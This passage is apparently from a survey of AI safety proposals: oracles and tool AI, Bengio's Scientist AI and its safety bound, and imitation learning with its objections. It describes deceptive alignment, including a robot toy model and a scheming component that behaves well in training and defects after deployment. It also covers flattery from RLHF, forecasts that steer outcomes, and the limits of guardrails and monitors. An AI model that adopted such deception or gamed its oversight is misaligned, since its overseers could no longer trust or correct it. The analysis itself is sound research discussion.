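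Explanations that people can check are still missing. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence that codes for a cancer-curing protein, no human can confirm by thought alone that the protein will fold as predicted. Language models will write a fluent explanation of either, but nothing guarantees that it gives the real reason for the answer. People can check some answers without an explanation. A computer can check a formal proof, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. But people can't test advice about running a country in these ways before acting on it.

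Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a reader, in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle reports that death is unavoidable and close, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. This requires the program to choose its report for the effect on the reader, which step 4 of Karnofsky's design does not do. The example therefore fails as an objection to his pseudocode, but the move to deep learning made the objection stronger, because chatbots do not follow that pseudocode. RLHF scores the text that a rater reads, so calculating and reporting are no longer separate steps, and training favours reports that please people. The tendency of chatbots to flatter their users is a mild result.

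A base model can answer questions although it never planned what to learn, so Yudkowsky was wrong to argue that every possible oracle needs goals in order to think. The powerful optimization took place during training, on fixed text, and the finished network does not have to continue it. His argument may apply again to models that developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length, since those models choose which approaches to try and what to look up.

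### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can change the world even if it only makes predictions. Suppose that a bank fails with probability 5% if the oracle publishes a forecast of 5%, because depositors stay calm, and with probability 99% if it publishes 99%, because they all withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate. Suppose also that developers train the oracle on how its published forecasts turn out. They use the common logarithmic score, which awards ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. An accurate forecast of probability p then has an expected score of

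p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This comes to −0.20 for the calm forecast and −0.06 for the panic forecast. The panic forecast scores better because its outcome is more certain. This training would push the oracle towards causing bank runs, even though nobody gave it a goal about banks.

One remedy is a counterfactual oracle. A computer erases a small random share of the answers before anyone can read them, and developers score the oracle only on those. An erased forecast can't cause a panic, so the oracle can't raise its score by choosing forecasts that would cause one. It therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This works for next month's rainfall but is less useful for a question like the bank's, where the user wants to know what will happen once the forecast is out.

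The question has changed for base models, because their predictions cannot alter the text they learn from. The objection applies again once developers train a model on the results of forecasts that people acted on.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

One objection to Tool AI is that a safe tool does little good if everybody builds agents instead. Karnofsky had heard this objection and replied that a programmer reckless enough to unleash an agent in a race for power was unlikely to apply MIRI's safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures against such people. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture and a trading program places its own orders, because getting approval each time isn't worth the effort.

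In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act for themselves and learn by reinforcement. *Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool AI may advise its user to let it act. The AI is the most capable resource its user has, so the best plan it can find may be one that it carries out itself.

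Branwen was right about economic value. Developers turned language models into agents because customers wanted agents, as *Aren’t AIs just tools?* observes in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who would prefer a different course, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the world is "demanding and building" agents.

The claim about intelligence was only half right. Pretraining probably still supplies most of what a model knows, although reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent improvement. The strongest systems are now predictors that developers have turned into agents, which fits neither Karnofsky's picture nor Branwen's very well. A tool therefore has to be useful in a world full of agents, though none of this makes tools dangerous.

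### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

Bengio's team proposed such a tool, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would model the world without pursuing goals in it. It could help human scientists, support research on safer AI, and serve as a guardrail by checking what agents propose to do. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues then worked out a detailed safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

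The core of the design is a predictor, Q. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, which is the result of starting with a broad prior, which might favour simple explanations, and updating it on n recorded observations. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers, though they can be wrong, depend on the prior, the model and the data, and never on the effects of giving those answers.

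If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would tend to repeat the claim. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why LawZero wants to rewrite the training data. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve the plain factual form for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

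On most subjects, the data consist almost entirely of communication acts, so the design includes a second component, the Explainer, which suggests statements that might account for a record. When the record is "A said X", the Explainer's suggestions must include "X is true", and the predictor must give that statement a probability. Training favours the explanations that best account for everything people said and instruments measured.

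A calculation with invented numbers shows the intended effect. Suppose the predictor initially gives a new drug a 10% chance of working. The maker's brochure says the drug works, but the maker would print this with probability 95% if it were true and 90% if it were false. The brochure therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability to 10.5%. A thousand more copies add nothing, because they all have the same cause. A trial result that is 16 times as likely if the drug works then raises the probability to 65%. A user could ask this predictor either what the maker would say or whether the drug works, and get different answers. Predictors that imitate human authors directly answer only the first question.

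Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained in this way will explain human ambitions and lies without copying them. That depends on the factual form keeping its meaning in fields such as psychology and politics, where the training data contain few confirmed facts. They give reasons to expect that it will, but call this a premise that researchers must test. They also say what the data labelling must achieve, including treating most sources as communication acts, but do not provide an algorithm for doing it.

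### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

The other main requirement is that developers must never reward, penalize or select a predictor based on the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, as well as the seemingly harmless practice of saving several versions of the network, publishing forecasts from each, and keeping the version whose forecasts turned out best. In the bank example, this would select the version that caused the panic. Developers may record what happened after a forecast, but only as ordinary data for a later training run. The rule somewhat resembles short-sighted training, in which a step earns credit only for its immediate score.

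The predictor still has to foresee the effects of its own answers, or it would be wrong about the bank. It therefore learns to estimate what would happen if the system published a given answer q. A published forecast is consistent when

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" means that something outside the predictor sets the published answer to q. Both 5% and 99% pass this test. Ordinary code around the predictor then chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The choice is now in a place where people can inspect it. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is still an open problem.

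Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. If the prior assigns two futures equal probability, swapping them must make no difference to training. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor outputs, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the marker to position 7 by outputting 75% whenever the marker is left of 7 and 25% whenever it is right of 7. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images cannot do this, because it would have to steer equally towards −7. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They require this symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will inevitably make some asymmetric errors.

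### The safety bound

Training that ignores the effects of a network's outputs does not push the network towards a hidden goal, but the network might still acquire one by accident. The central theorem of *Safety from Honesty* concerns this possibility.

It assumes the predictor works behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) If the rise reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite this check, using it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than an overall limit. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor usually has to underestimate the harm many times, in ways that fit together.

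The theorem is short:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose a vast number of networks with random weights are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest value, across all bands, of the fraction that is dangerous. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band, at any point during training. The proof is that after training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is too.

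Suppose that R_shell is one in a trillion and that training makes dangerous networks at most a thousand times as common within a band. The chance of getting one is then at most 10⁻¹² × 10³, or one in a billion. If R_shell stays the same but training can make them a trillion times as common, the bound becomes 10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1, which is useless because no probability is greater than 1. Dangerous networks are equally rare among random ones in both cases, so their rarity alone doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce one. Networks that can translate French are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training produces them. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so the claim that it is small needs a separate argument.

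That argument is that nothing in the training signal singles out the dangerous networks, so training could concentrate on them only if danger happened to correlate with something the signal does respond to. For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

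The independence assumption is doubtful because a neural network uses the same internal features to answer many questions. If a single mistaken belief, such as the belief that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, produces all 10,000 errors, the fraction is 1%, and a C_bad of 100 is enough to make the bound worthless. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume independence and that their figure is only an illustration. They also warn that dangerous networks may be much less rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss, and they say that neither term can be computed directly in practice.

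They offer a simpler result for readers who reject the argument about C_bad. With enough computation the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so it is safe if the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail. That the honest posterior is safe there is also an assumption, because many small risks can add up. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of a disaster by up to 0.01, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise them by 0.009. If the effects add, the answers raise the log-odds by 9 in total, which turns a risk of one in a million into about one in 124.

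### Outside the guarantee

The guarantee does not cover people misusing an honest predictor, interactions among several predictors, or deliberate tampering with the training data. The theorem also measures danger by the honest posterior, so it does not count hazards that the data do not reveal. Most importantly, the guarantee does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

Such agents would be easy to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself explains that someone could ask the system how to reach a goal and keep feeding it the results of each action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans a safe version, which would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then decide what to do based on those estimates. This design is close to Karnofsky's pseudocode with "report" changed to "carry out".

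The old worry about strong optimizers applies to that search even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose one candidate plan in a million is harmful but passes the predictor's check. A search through 100 million candidates will include about a hundred such plans, and it may pick one if harmful shortcuts score well. To address this, Bengio proposes training the planner and the guardrail together and keeping the planner from optimizing hard where the guardrail is uncertain, but the 2026 theorem does not cover this arrangement.

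Readers of the 2025 proposal raised objections that also apply to the later one. One reader thought it distinguished too sharply between predicting and acting. A network that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player when somebody plays its top-graded move. A defender replied that agents are worrying because training selects their outputs to cause certain outcomes, whatever people do in response, whereas an oracle's outputs have to meet a standard of truth that does not depend on the response. The reply seems right about where a hidden goal would come from, but it is less help in another reader's example, where someone asks an oracle for a robot's control program and installs it without reading it.

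The same critic suggested that several models of the world might fit the data equally well but give different answers, so a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. The honest posterior averages over all the models in proportion to their probability, so it doesn't choose among them. But a real network only approximates that average, and its errors could favour one model over another. The objection therefore depends on whether those errors are coordinated, which C_bad and R_shell are supposed to measure.

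Another comment was that if agency makes a system more efficient, a system without it will need more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra training might itself produce agency. Nobody has measured this. It is easier to estimate how much computation a guardrail would add. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agreed that using an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor an agent would roughly double the computation, though he expects that a guardrail could be smaller because it specializes in predicting harm.

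### Which objections have an answer

The objection about self-fulfilling forecasts has an answer under stated assumptions. Developers can train a predictor without any reward that depends on how its published forecasts turn out, whereas the objection assumed that an oracle would have such a reward. They also need the predictor to answer what-if questions accurately, and they must choose among consistent forecasts by a rule that people can read.

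Scientist AI partly meets the demand for explanations that people can check. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement that the Explainer suggests, and the final result depends on those probabilities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in words. The worry that a hidden goal could arise by accident is still unanswered, because the theorem reduces it to two quantities that nobody has measured. Bengio largely accepts the objection about competition from agents and offers Scientist AI first as a guardrail for them.

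The assumptions can be tested experimentally, although in the interview Bengio described even a rough early version as still only planned. Researchers could test the labelling by training two small predictors on the same records, except that one training set contains a hundred times as many copies of some false claim. If the predictor trained on the extra copies gives the claim a higher probability of being true than the other does, the labels are not working. The most useful test claims would come from subjects such as history, where confirmed facts are scarce.

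Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the bound by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. But if 100 training runs produce no dangerous predictor, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%, a much weaker limit than one in a billion.

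A better experiment would vary the number of errors that a harm requires. Researchers could use a toy world like the one with the moving marker and define harms that need one, two or three underestimates of risk. If 10% of the trained predictors make one such error and the errors are independent, about 1% should make two and 0.1% should make three. If the rate instead stayed near 10%, that would mean one shared flaw causes all the errors, and the case for a tiny R_shell would fail. To estimate C_bad, researchers would also need untrained networks with the same loss, which are so hard to find by chance that finding them would require special sampling methods.

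To test whether it helps to ban rewards based on how published forecasts turn out, researchers could train a second group of predictors with those rewards. If both groups steered the marker equally often, the ban would be giving little protection. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with larger networks. If larger networks steered more often even when they had never been rewarded for their forecasts' effects, the old objection to oracles would apply to Scientist AI too.

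## AI that imitates people: from human imitation to pretrained predictors

LawZero wants Scientist AI to estimate what is true, regardless of what people say. An older and simpler idea is to train an AI to do what a person would do in the same situation. If the imitation is good, a laboratory could run a thousand imitations of a careful researcher, which should be about as dangerous as a thousand careful researchers. The idea became more important when language models appeared, because a base model is a kind of imitator, trained mostly on things people wrote.

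### Why imitation looked safe

In imitation learning, developers record situations and what a person did in each one. They then adjust a network to give the recorded actions higher probability. To use the network, they give it a new situation and draw an action from its probabilities. If the action is the next word of a text, the procedure is the same as pretraining.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) begin their defence of imitation learning, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, with a short argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, whereas training pushes it towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a person's. Anyone who predicts catastrophe should thus have to justify every step with care. Cohen and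 Hutter do not extend this argument to reinforcement learning, which they consider a serious threat and which trains systems to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

One critic agreed that AI that imitates people would be safe, but mainly because it would not be very powerful. The critic thought the argument from human behavior was weak, since nobody has ever been able to rule the world and we therefore have no data on what people do with total power. A defender answered that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they have enough to dominate others. The critic disagreed, and would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted $10 trillion without other people's consent, given the chance.

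The criticism weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since few people would want everyone dead, including their own families. But tyranny remains possible. The risk also depends on how people use the imitator. A thousand fast copies working together have abilities that no recorded person had, so any prediction of what a person would do in that position, including the network's, is a guess.

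### The part that steers attention

Cohen and Hutter go on to rebut six objections. The oldest adapts the argument about oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Even if a base model can predict without goals, a very strong predictor might contain a part that chooses what to compute next. Applied to imitators, the objection has four steps:

1. Very good prediction of people requires choices about which facts to attend to and which thoughts to pursue.
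2. Those choices serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources.
4. The part that makes the choices will recognize this and try to take control.

The rebuttal concerns what this part would have to believe. To choose well, it needs a model of each choice's consequences, and two models fit all its past observations. In the narrow model, a choice affects only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the wide model, a choice changes the state of a computer on Earth and can affect the rest of the world through it. Both models have been right every time, because choices inside a calculation have never had a visible effect outside before the calculation finished.

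A learner that favours simpler explanations will then favour the narrow model. If the wide model takes 30 more bits to describe and each bit halves its weight, the narrow model starts with an advantage of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. It keeps that advantage for as long as the two models make the same predictions.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model requires more than the understanding of Earth the network already needs to predict people, even though Earth includes the computer. Earth contains only the choices the part actually makes. To plan, the part must compare these with choices it does not make, so the wide model needs an additional rule for inserting a hypothetical choice into one particular computer and working out what follows. A part could therefore know a great deal about the world without having any model in which it acts on the world.

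This answer is convincing for a network that makes one prediction at a time from fixed data. Its weakest point is the premise that choices have had no visible effects outside the network. Cohen and Hutter consider accidental effects, such as a calculation that disturbs the hardware, and reasonably think them too rare to teach the network anything. Ordinary use is a bigger problem, because an agent receives the results of its commands. If training includes such episodes, the narrow model predicts them badly and soon loses its advantage. The answer therefore does not cover an agent that learns from the results of its actions.

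### Simulated beings who plant errors

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a much stranger objection about an idealized predictor that, like AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis. It gives a hypothesis written as an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Theorists call this weighting the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior.

Some short programs describe whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by very simple rules and produce rich patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and work out that predictors elsewhere use their universe as a hypothesis. They could then broadcast data at random, hoping to match the data some predictor has received so far. If they succeeded, the predictor would treat their universe as a good explanation of its data. At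 an important moment, they could broadcast a wrong value, chosen so that people who rely on the prediction build an AI that serves the beings' interests.

Cohen and Hutter compare this explanation of the data with a more direct one. The beings cannot see Earth, so they have to pick a world at random from all those that are important and open to manipulation, and happen to pick ours. But the predictor could leave out the beings and simply assume that its data come from a world picked at random from that set. The lengths of the two explanations in bits are

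L(beings) = b + w + c

L(direct) = d + w + c

Here w is the number of bits needed to pick out our world, and c is the number needed to say where in it someone recorded the data. These are the same in both cases. The dispute is about b, the length of a description of a universe whose beings would do all this, and d, the length of a direct description of the set of worlds. Cohen and Hutter think d is much smaller than b. The beings would have to be intelligent and willing to spend resources on a scheme whose results they could never check.

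If d is ten bits smaller than b, the direct explanation is about a thousand times as likely, and if d is ten bits larger, it is about a thousandth as likely. The rebuttal's weak point is that nobody can calculate d or b. Christiano replied to Cohen that the beings could send their data in many ways at once, for example in rare high-energy collisions or in clumps of matter the size of stars. They might then match far more of the possible rules for reading data out of a universe than a single camera on Earth does. Cohen answered that the beings would have no evidence about which rule applied, so intelligence and effort would not help them guess.

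In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, after once rejecting it. Beings who care only about decision makers have already narrowed down where the data could come from, whereas a direct explanation has to distinguish an observer from, say, the inside of a star. However, their universe would have to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly quickly and contain a lot of computing power, and they would have to care very much about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that the universal prior cannot be computed, so beings inside a program could neither use it nor simulate anyone who does.

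The question has changed for neural networks, because a network that spends a fraction of a second on each word cannot simulate a universe for long enough that life evolves. At most, it could reach a similar conclusion by ordinary reasoning, much as a person might decide that the world is a simulation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) takes this possibility seriously. If a prompt describes something improbable enough, the best explanation may be that someone is simulating the scene, and the model's output may then depend on how it predicts the simulators will act.

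### Deceptive alignment

The best known of the six objections comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and four other researchers. The paper analyses how an inner optimizer might behave well in training only because this serves some other goal. If it performed badly, training would alter it, and the altered system might no longer pursue that goal. The paper introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for this possibility, which Bensinger later raised against Barnett.

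Its example is a robot that starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid. Training is supposed to make it go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two of its five runs are training, and any visit to B during training permanently changes its goal to A. If the robot goes straight to B, it gets there once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the remaining three. In general, with n runs after training, deception gets the robot n visits to B instead of one, so it does better by deceiving whenever n is greater than one.

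The system must have a goal that extends past the next change to its weights, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the selection to end. Hubinger and his coauthors argued that this could happen, and treated how likely it is as a separate question.

Cohen and Hutter point out that these examples involve reinforcement learning, so they construct one for imitators. In it, the network contains an imitating component, which works out what a person would do, and a scheming component with its own goal. The scheming component passes on the imitating component's answer during training, then substitutes another answer after deployment.

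Cohen and Hutter reply that imitation training selects components only for their contribution to the present prediction, so a component need not believe in a world that continues after the present calculation. Without that belief, it has no reason to wait for anything. They also argue that the scheming component could not protect itself. During training, its only useful act is to approve the imitating component's answer, so training should replace it with a fixed "yes" or put its weights to better use.

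It is possible to estimate how strong this pressure would be. Let g be the share of the output that the scheming component leaves to the imitating one, and p the probability that the imitating component gives to the recorded action. If the rest of the output goes to actions that people never take, the training loss is

−ln(g · p) = −ln p − ln g

A fixed "yes" makes g equal to 1, which reduces the loss by −ln g, where g is the original value. If g was 0.9, the reduction is about 0.1, which puts substantial pressure on training to make the change. If g was 0.9999, the reduction is about 0.0001, and if g was already 1, it is zero. The more completely the scheming component cooperates, the less direct pressure training creates to remove it.

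Cohen and Hutter rely on indirect pressures that might still do so, such as a general tendency towards simpler networks or competition for the component's weights. They give the example of a network that learns to identify both pictures and music but then trains only on pictures, so its ability to identify music decays. This reliance on indirect pressures is the weakest point in their rebuttal. They concede that it is no "knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design, and that shared weights complicate it.

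By 2023, Hubinger had moved some way towards their conclusion, judging with colleagues that the case for deceptive alignment was "substantially weaker" for predictive models. Hubinger and colleagues expect deception mainly when the intended goal is hard to describe, because a network can then be simpler if it has an easily described goal and works out the intended one only to pretend to have it. "Satisfy human preferences" is hard to describe even for a system that knows the world well, while "predict the next token" is fairly easy. Pretraining also gives a model no direct incentive to pursue anything beyond predicting the next token, and little incentive to learn about its own situation.

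They name three limits to this. A predictor also has to learn how its developers collected the text, which makes the prediction goal less simple than it sounds. Knowing about its own situation eventually helps it make better predictions, such as when the text is about AI systems. Because people plan ahead, a network that predicts them well must contain machinery for long-term planning, which later training could repurpose.

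### Three shorter objections

David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter answer that no person in the data ever took over the world to make sure a task got finished, and that a network capable of doing so could surely distinguish this from what a person would do. In a 2022 story by Branwen, a model starts to treat its own recent actions as the beginning of a tale about an AI takeover and continues the tale. The reply is that human authors do not know a plan that would work, so imitating them will not produce one.

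Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. That is true, but a plan inside a simulation has no effect until something carries it out. This reply and the one to Branwen are somewhat weaker once developers give a model tools, because even a crude plan from a story can do damage if a program executes it.

### Predicting a text and writing it

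An imitator that acts like the people in its data may still be more intelligent than they are. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, also from 2023, Yudkowsky imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's writer chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,051. A model that processes the page from left to right reaches 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large primes, factoring is vastly harder than multiplying.

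Other text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist copies down experimental results that a model has to predict. A writer may spend days on a page whose words the model has to predict immediately. Predicting a person's mistake requires detailed knowledge of that person, which making the mistake does not. A model therefore still has room to improve in training after it has matched the people who wrote its data. Yudkowsky concluded that a language model's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if such a model thought as people do.

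Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, agreed that human intelligence is no upper limit but thought the comparison was confused. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and there is no limit to how hard it would be to do that perfectly either. We can't infer much about what a system with limited resources will learn from how hard perfect performance would be. Predicting people's random errors would waste a network's capacity, so it probably won't learn to predict them well. Another participant gave the example of a rock, paper, scissors game in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program trained on this game may just win a third of the time. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that a model can't become smarter than the people whose text it imitates.

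Kulveit seems right that people can't learn how any particular model works from the argument and have to look inside the model. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research on how a model predicts where a line of text will end. The model represented features of the problem as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compared quantities by rotating the curves. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that models would not think like people, though only for one small task.

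A predictor may have abilities its outputs do not show. A model that can factor large numbers should still make a child's mistakes when it continues that child's homework. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what an imitator does, so it gives no protection if someone finds a way to use the same abilities for another purpose.

### Learning on the job

A person who starts a new job gets better at it over weeks and months. An imitator with fixed weights can use whatever is in its current text, but it learns nothing lasting. One critic of imitation considers this a crippling limit and illustrates it with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In the example, developers would train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, save copies from every stage, and train a second network to predict how each stage leads to the next. The critic is confident that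 this network could not, without further training, continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human player. The critic thinks pure imitation would likewise fail to reproduce a human expert's progress from confusion to understanding.

A defender thought a future imitator could keep improving if it played about as many games as AlphaZero does. The defender thought better imitators would copy how people learn as well as what they know.

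If the critic is right, developers who want a system that keeps learning will have to add another kind of training, and the system will then be only partly an imitator. The critic gives the example of a Pac-Man program that first imitates players who are kind to the ghosts and then learns from the game's score, which would soon make it stop being kind. Developers of language models have already added reinforcement learning, so the combined system needs a safety argument, whatever pure imitation might achieve.

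### When the likeliest author is an AI

A base model has to infer who is writing from the text so far. Hubinger and colleagues compare its training data to a camera's images. The model learns how the world produces the images, and a prompt is evidence about the scene in front of the camera. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution, as a real article with that title probably would. When the title instead presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least claimed to offer a solution. They proposed using such prompts to get predictions of unusually good human research, including on AI safety.

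A pretrained predictor may stop imitating people when the prompt describes something that people are unlikely to produce. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from brilliant human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. A predictor that had learned this would continue a 2022 game as a computer would. The same inference applies to research that people are unlikely to produce.

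Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI wrote 10% of the texts on some subject, and that an AI is 100 times as likely as a person to write something of the quality the prompt describes. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

(0.10 / 0.90) × 100 ≈ 11.1

Odds of 11.1 to 1 are a probability of about 92%, so a user who wanted excellent human work will mostly get the model's guess at what an AI would write. If the prompt describes ordinary work that people and AIs are equally likely to produce, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

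As AI-written text spreads on the web, the prior probability that an AI wrote a given text rises. With the likelihood ratio still at 100, a prior of 1% gives a posterior probability of 50%, and a prior of 50% gives 99%. Improvements in AI also raise the likelihood ratio. GPT-3.5 once ended an article about the future of AI with a statement that an AI had written it, though Hubinger and colleagues caution that the model's fine-tuning may have contributed.

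An AI author is not necessarily dangerous. The serious risk comes from prompts so ambitious that the most likely author is a powerful AI with bad intentions, which might publish a false "solution" to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if no such AI exists, because the predictor only has to treat such an AI as possible, as many people do. Even an imperfect imitation of it could do harm.

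Better prompts can reduce this risk only so far. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that a superintelligence already exists in secret and would fake whatever the prompt describes. If people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving the described result on their own, the probability that the superintelligence produced it would be about 9%. If their chance were only 1 in 100,000, that probability would be about 91%.

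Most of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues consider aim to make human authorship more likely. Developers could train only on older text or remove everything that an AI wrote, although a superintelligence could still act through human writers. Users could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories. They could also split a large project into many modest requests, but they could not safely feed the answers back into the model, because a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues think it is essentially impossible to get work safely in this way if no conceivable human society could produce it.

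AI-written text in the training data is a problem for the simple argument that imitators are safe, because Cohen and Hutter assume that people performed the recorded actions. A base model fits that assumption less well as developers include more of this text, even before any reinforcement learning.

### After reinforcement learning

One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called its question about a pure text predictor "academic in 2024" because developers were by then using RLHF, synthetic data and other methods. The arguments about imitators apply to current products only if this further training leaves some of the predictor intact.

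In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues described two possible effects of RLHF. The model might remain a predictor but now predict a particular kind of author, such as a helpful expert whose answers raters like. Developers could then use what they know about prompts to choose a safe author. Alternatively, training might discard most of the simulated expert and keep only the planning machinery, which would then control the model's own outputs. It would be very hard to tell which had happened. Hubinger and colleagues considered the first possibility plausible but uncertain.

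Reinforcement learning on long tasks weakens several of the protections. Outputs are scored on success rather than on resemblance to a person. The model sees the effects of its commands and benefits from knowing how developers will test it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests that a model is most likely to develop a goal extending past the next weight update when good performance requires it, for example when actions have permanent consequences across episodes. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the strength of that penalty partly determines how much of the safety argument remains.

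Cohen and Hutter do not claim otherwise. They advise regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and to spare imitators from burdensome rules meant for such agents. Their paper therefore offers little reassurance about the leading systems of 2026, which developers have trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

### Tests of each objection

Researchers could run the following tests on a base model, then repeat them on the same model after reinforcement learning. If a warning sign appeared only in the later run, that would be evidence that an objection applies again.

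The test for the part that steers attention would use small predictors whose internal choices can affect the outside world. For example, the time a predictor spends on one text could determine how easy the next one is, although training never gives it credit for making that text easier. If predictors learned to exploit this effect anyway, Cohen and Hutter's answer would fail even for pure prediction.

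If simulated beings interfered with a predictor, its errors would depend on how much is at stake. Researchers could test for this by comparing its performance on questions of equal difficulty but very different importance. If it did well on the unimportant questions and badly on the important ones, they would have to rule out more ordinary explanations before attributing the difference to interference.

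Researchers can test whether imitation training removes a scheming component by deliberately building one in. They train a network to behave differently when it sees a certain signal, continue training on human data that never contain the signal, and measure how long the hidden behaviour lasts. If Cohen and Hutter's argument is right, the behaviour will fade. If it lasted, and lasted longer in larger networks, the deceptive alignment objection would be considerably stronger. The objection also requires that training creates such components, which this experiment would not show.

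Krueger's objection would gain support if an imitator did some kind of task using extreme methods that no person in its data had ever used. Branwen's would gain support if a model wrote a takeover story containing a plan that worked in reality. Yudkowsky's would gain support if a planner that a model was simulating began to influence the computer running the model.

The worry about AI authors is the easiest to test. Researchers could ask a base model to continue texts of increasing quality and to estimate each time whether an AI wrote them. Experts could then check whether the continuations contain more hidden errors or manipulation once the texts are better than people can write. Of all these objections, this one applies most directly to pure predictors, because the model needs no hidden goal. It only has to infer correctly who is likely to have written the text it reads.

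## Short-sighted AI: from approval-directed agents to MONA

An imitator does what a person would do. A less restrictive design lets the AI take actions no person would have thought of, as long as a person would rate each one highly when the AI takes it. Later results don't affect the AI's reward, so it should have no reason to plan for them. Researchers call such a system myopic, or short-sighted.

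### Acting on approval

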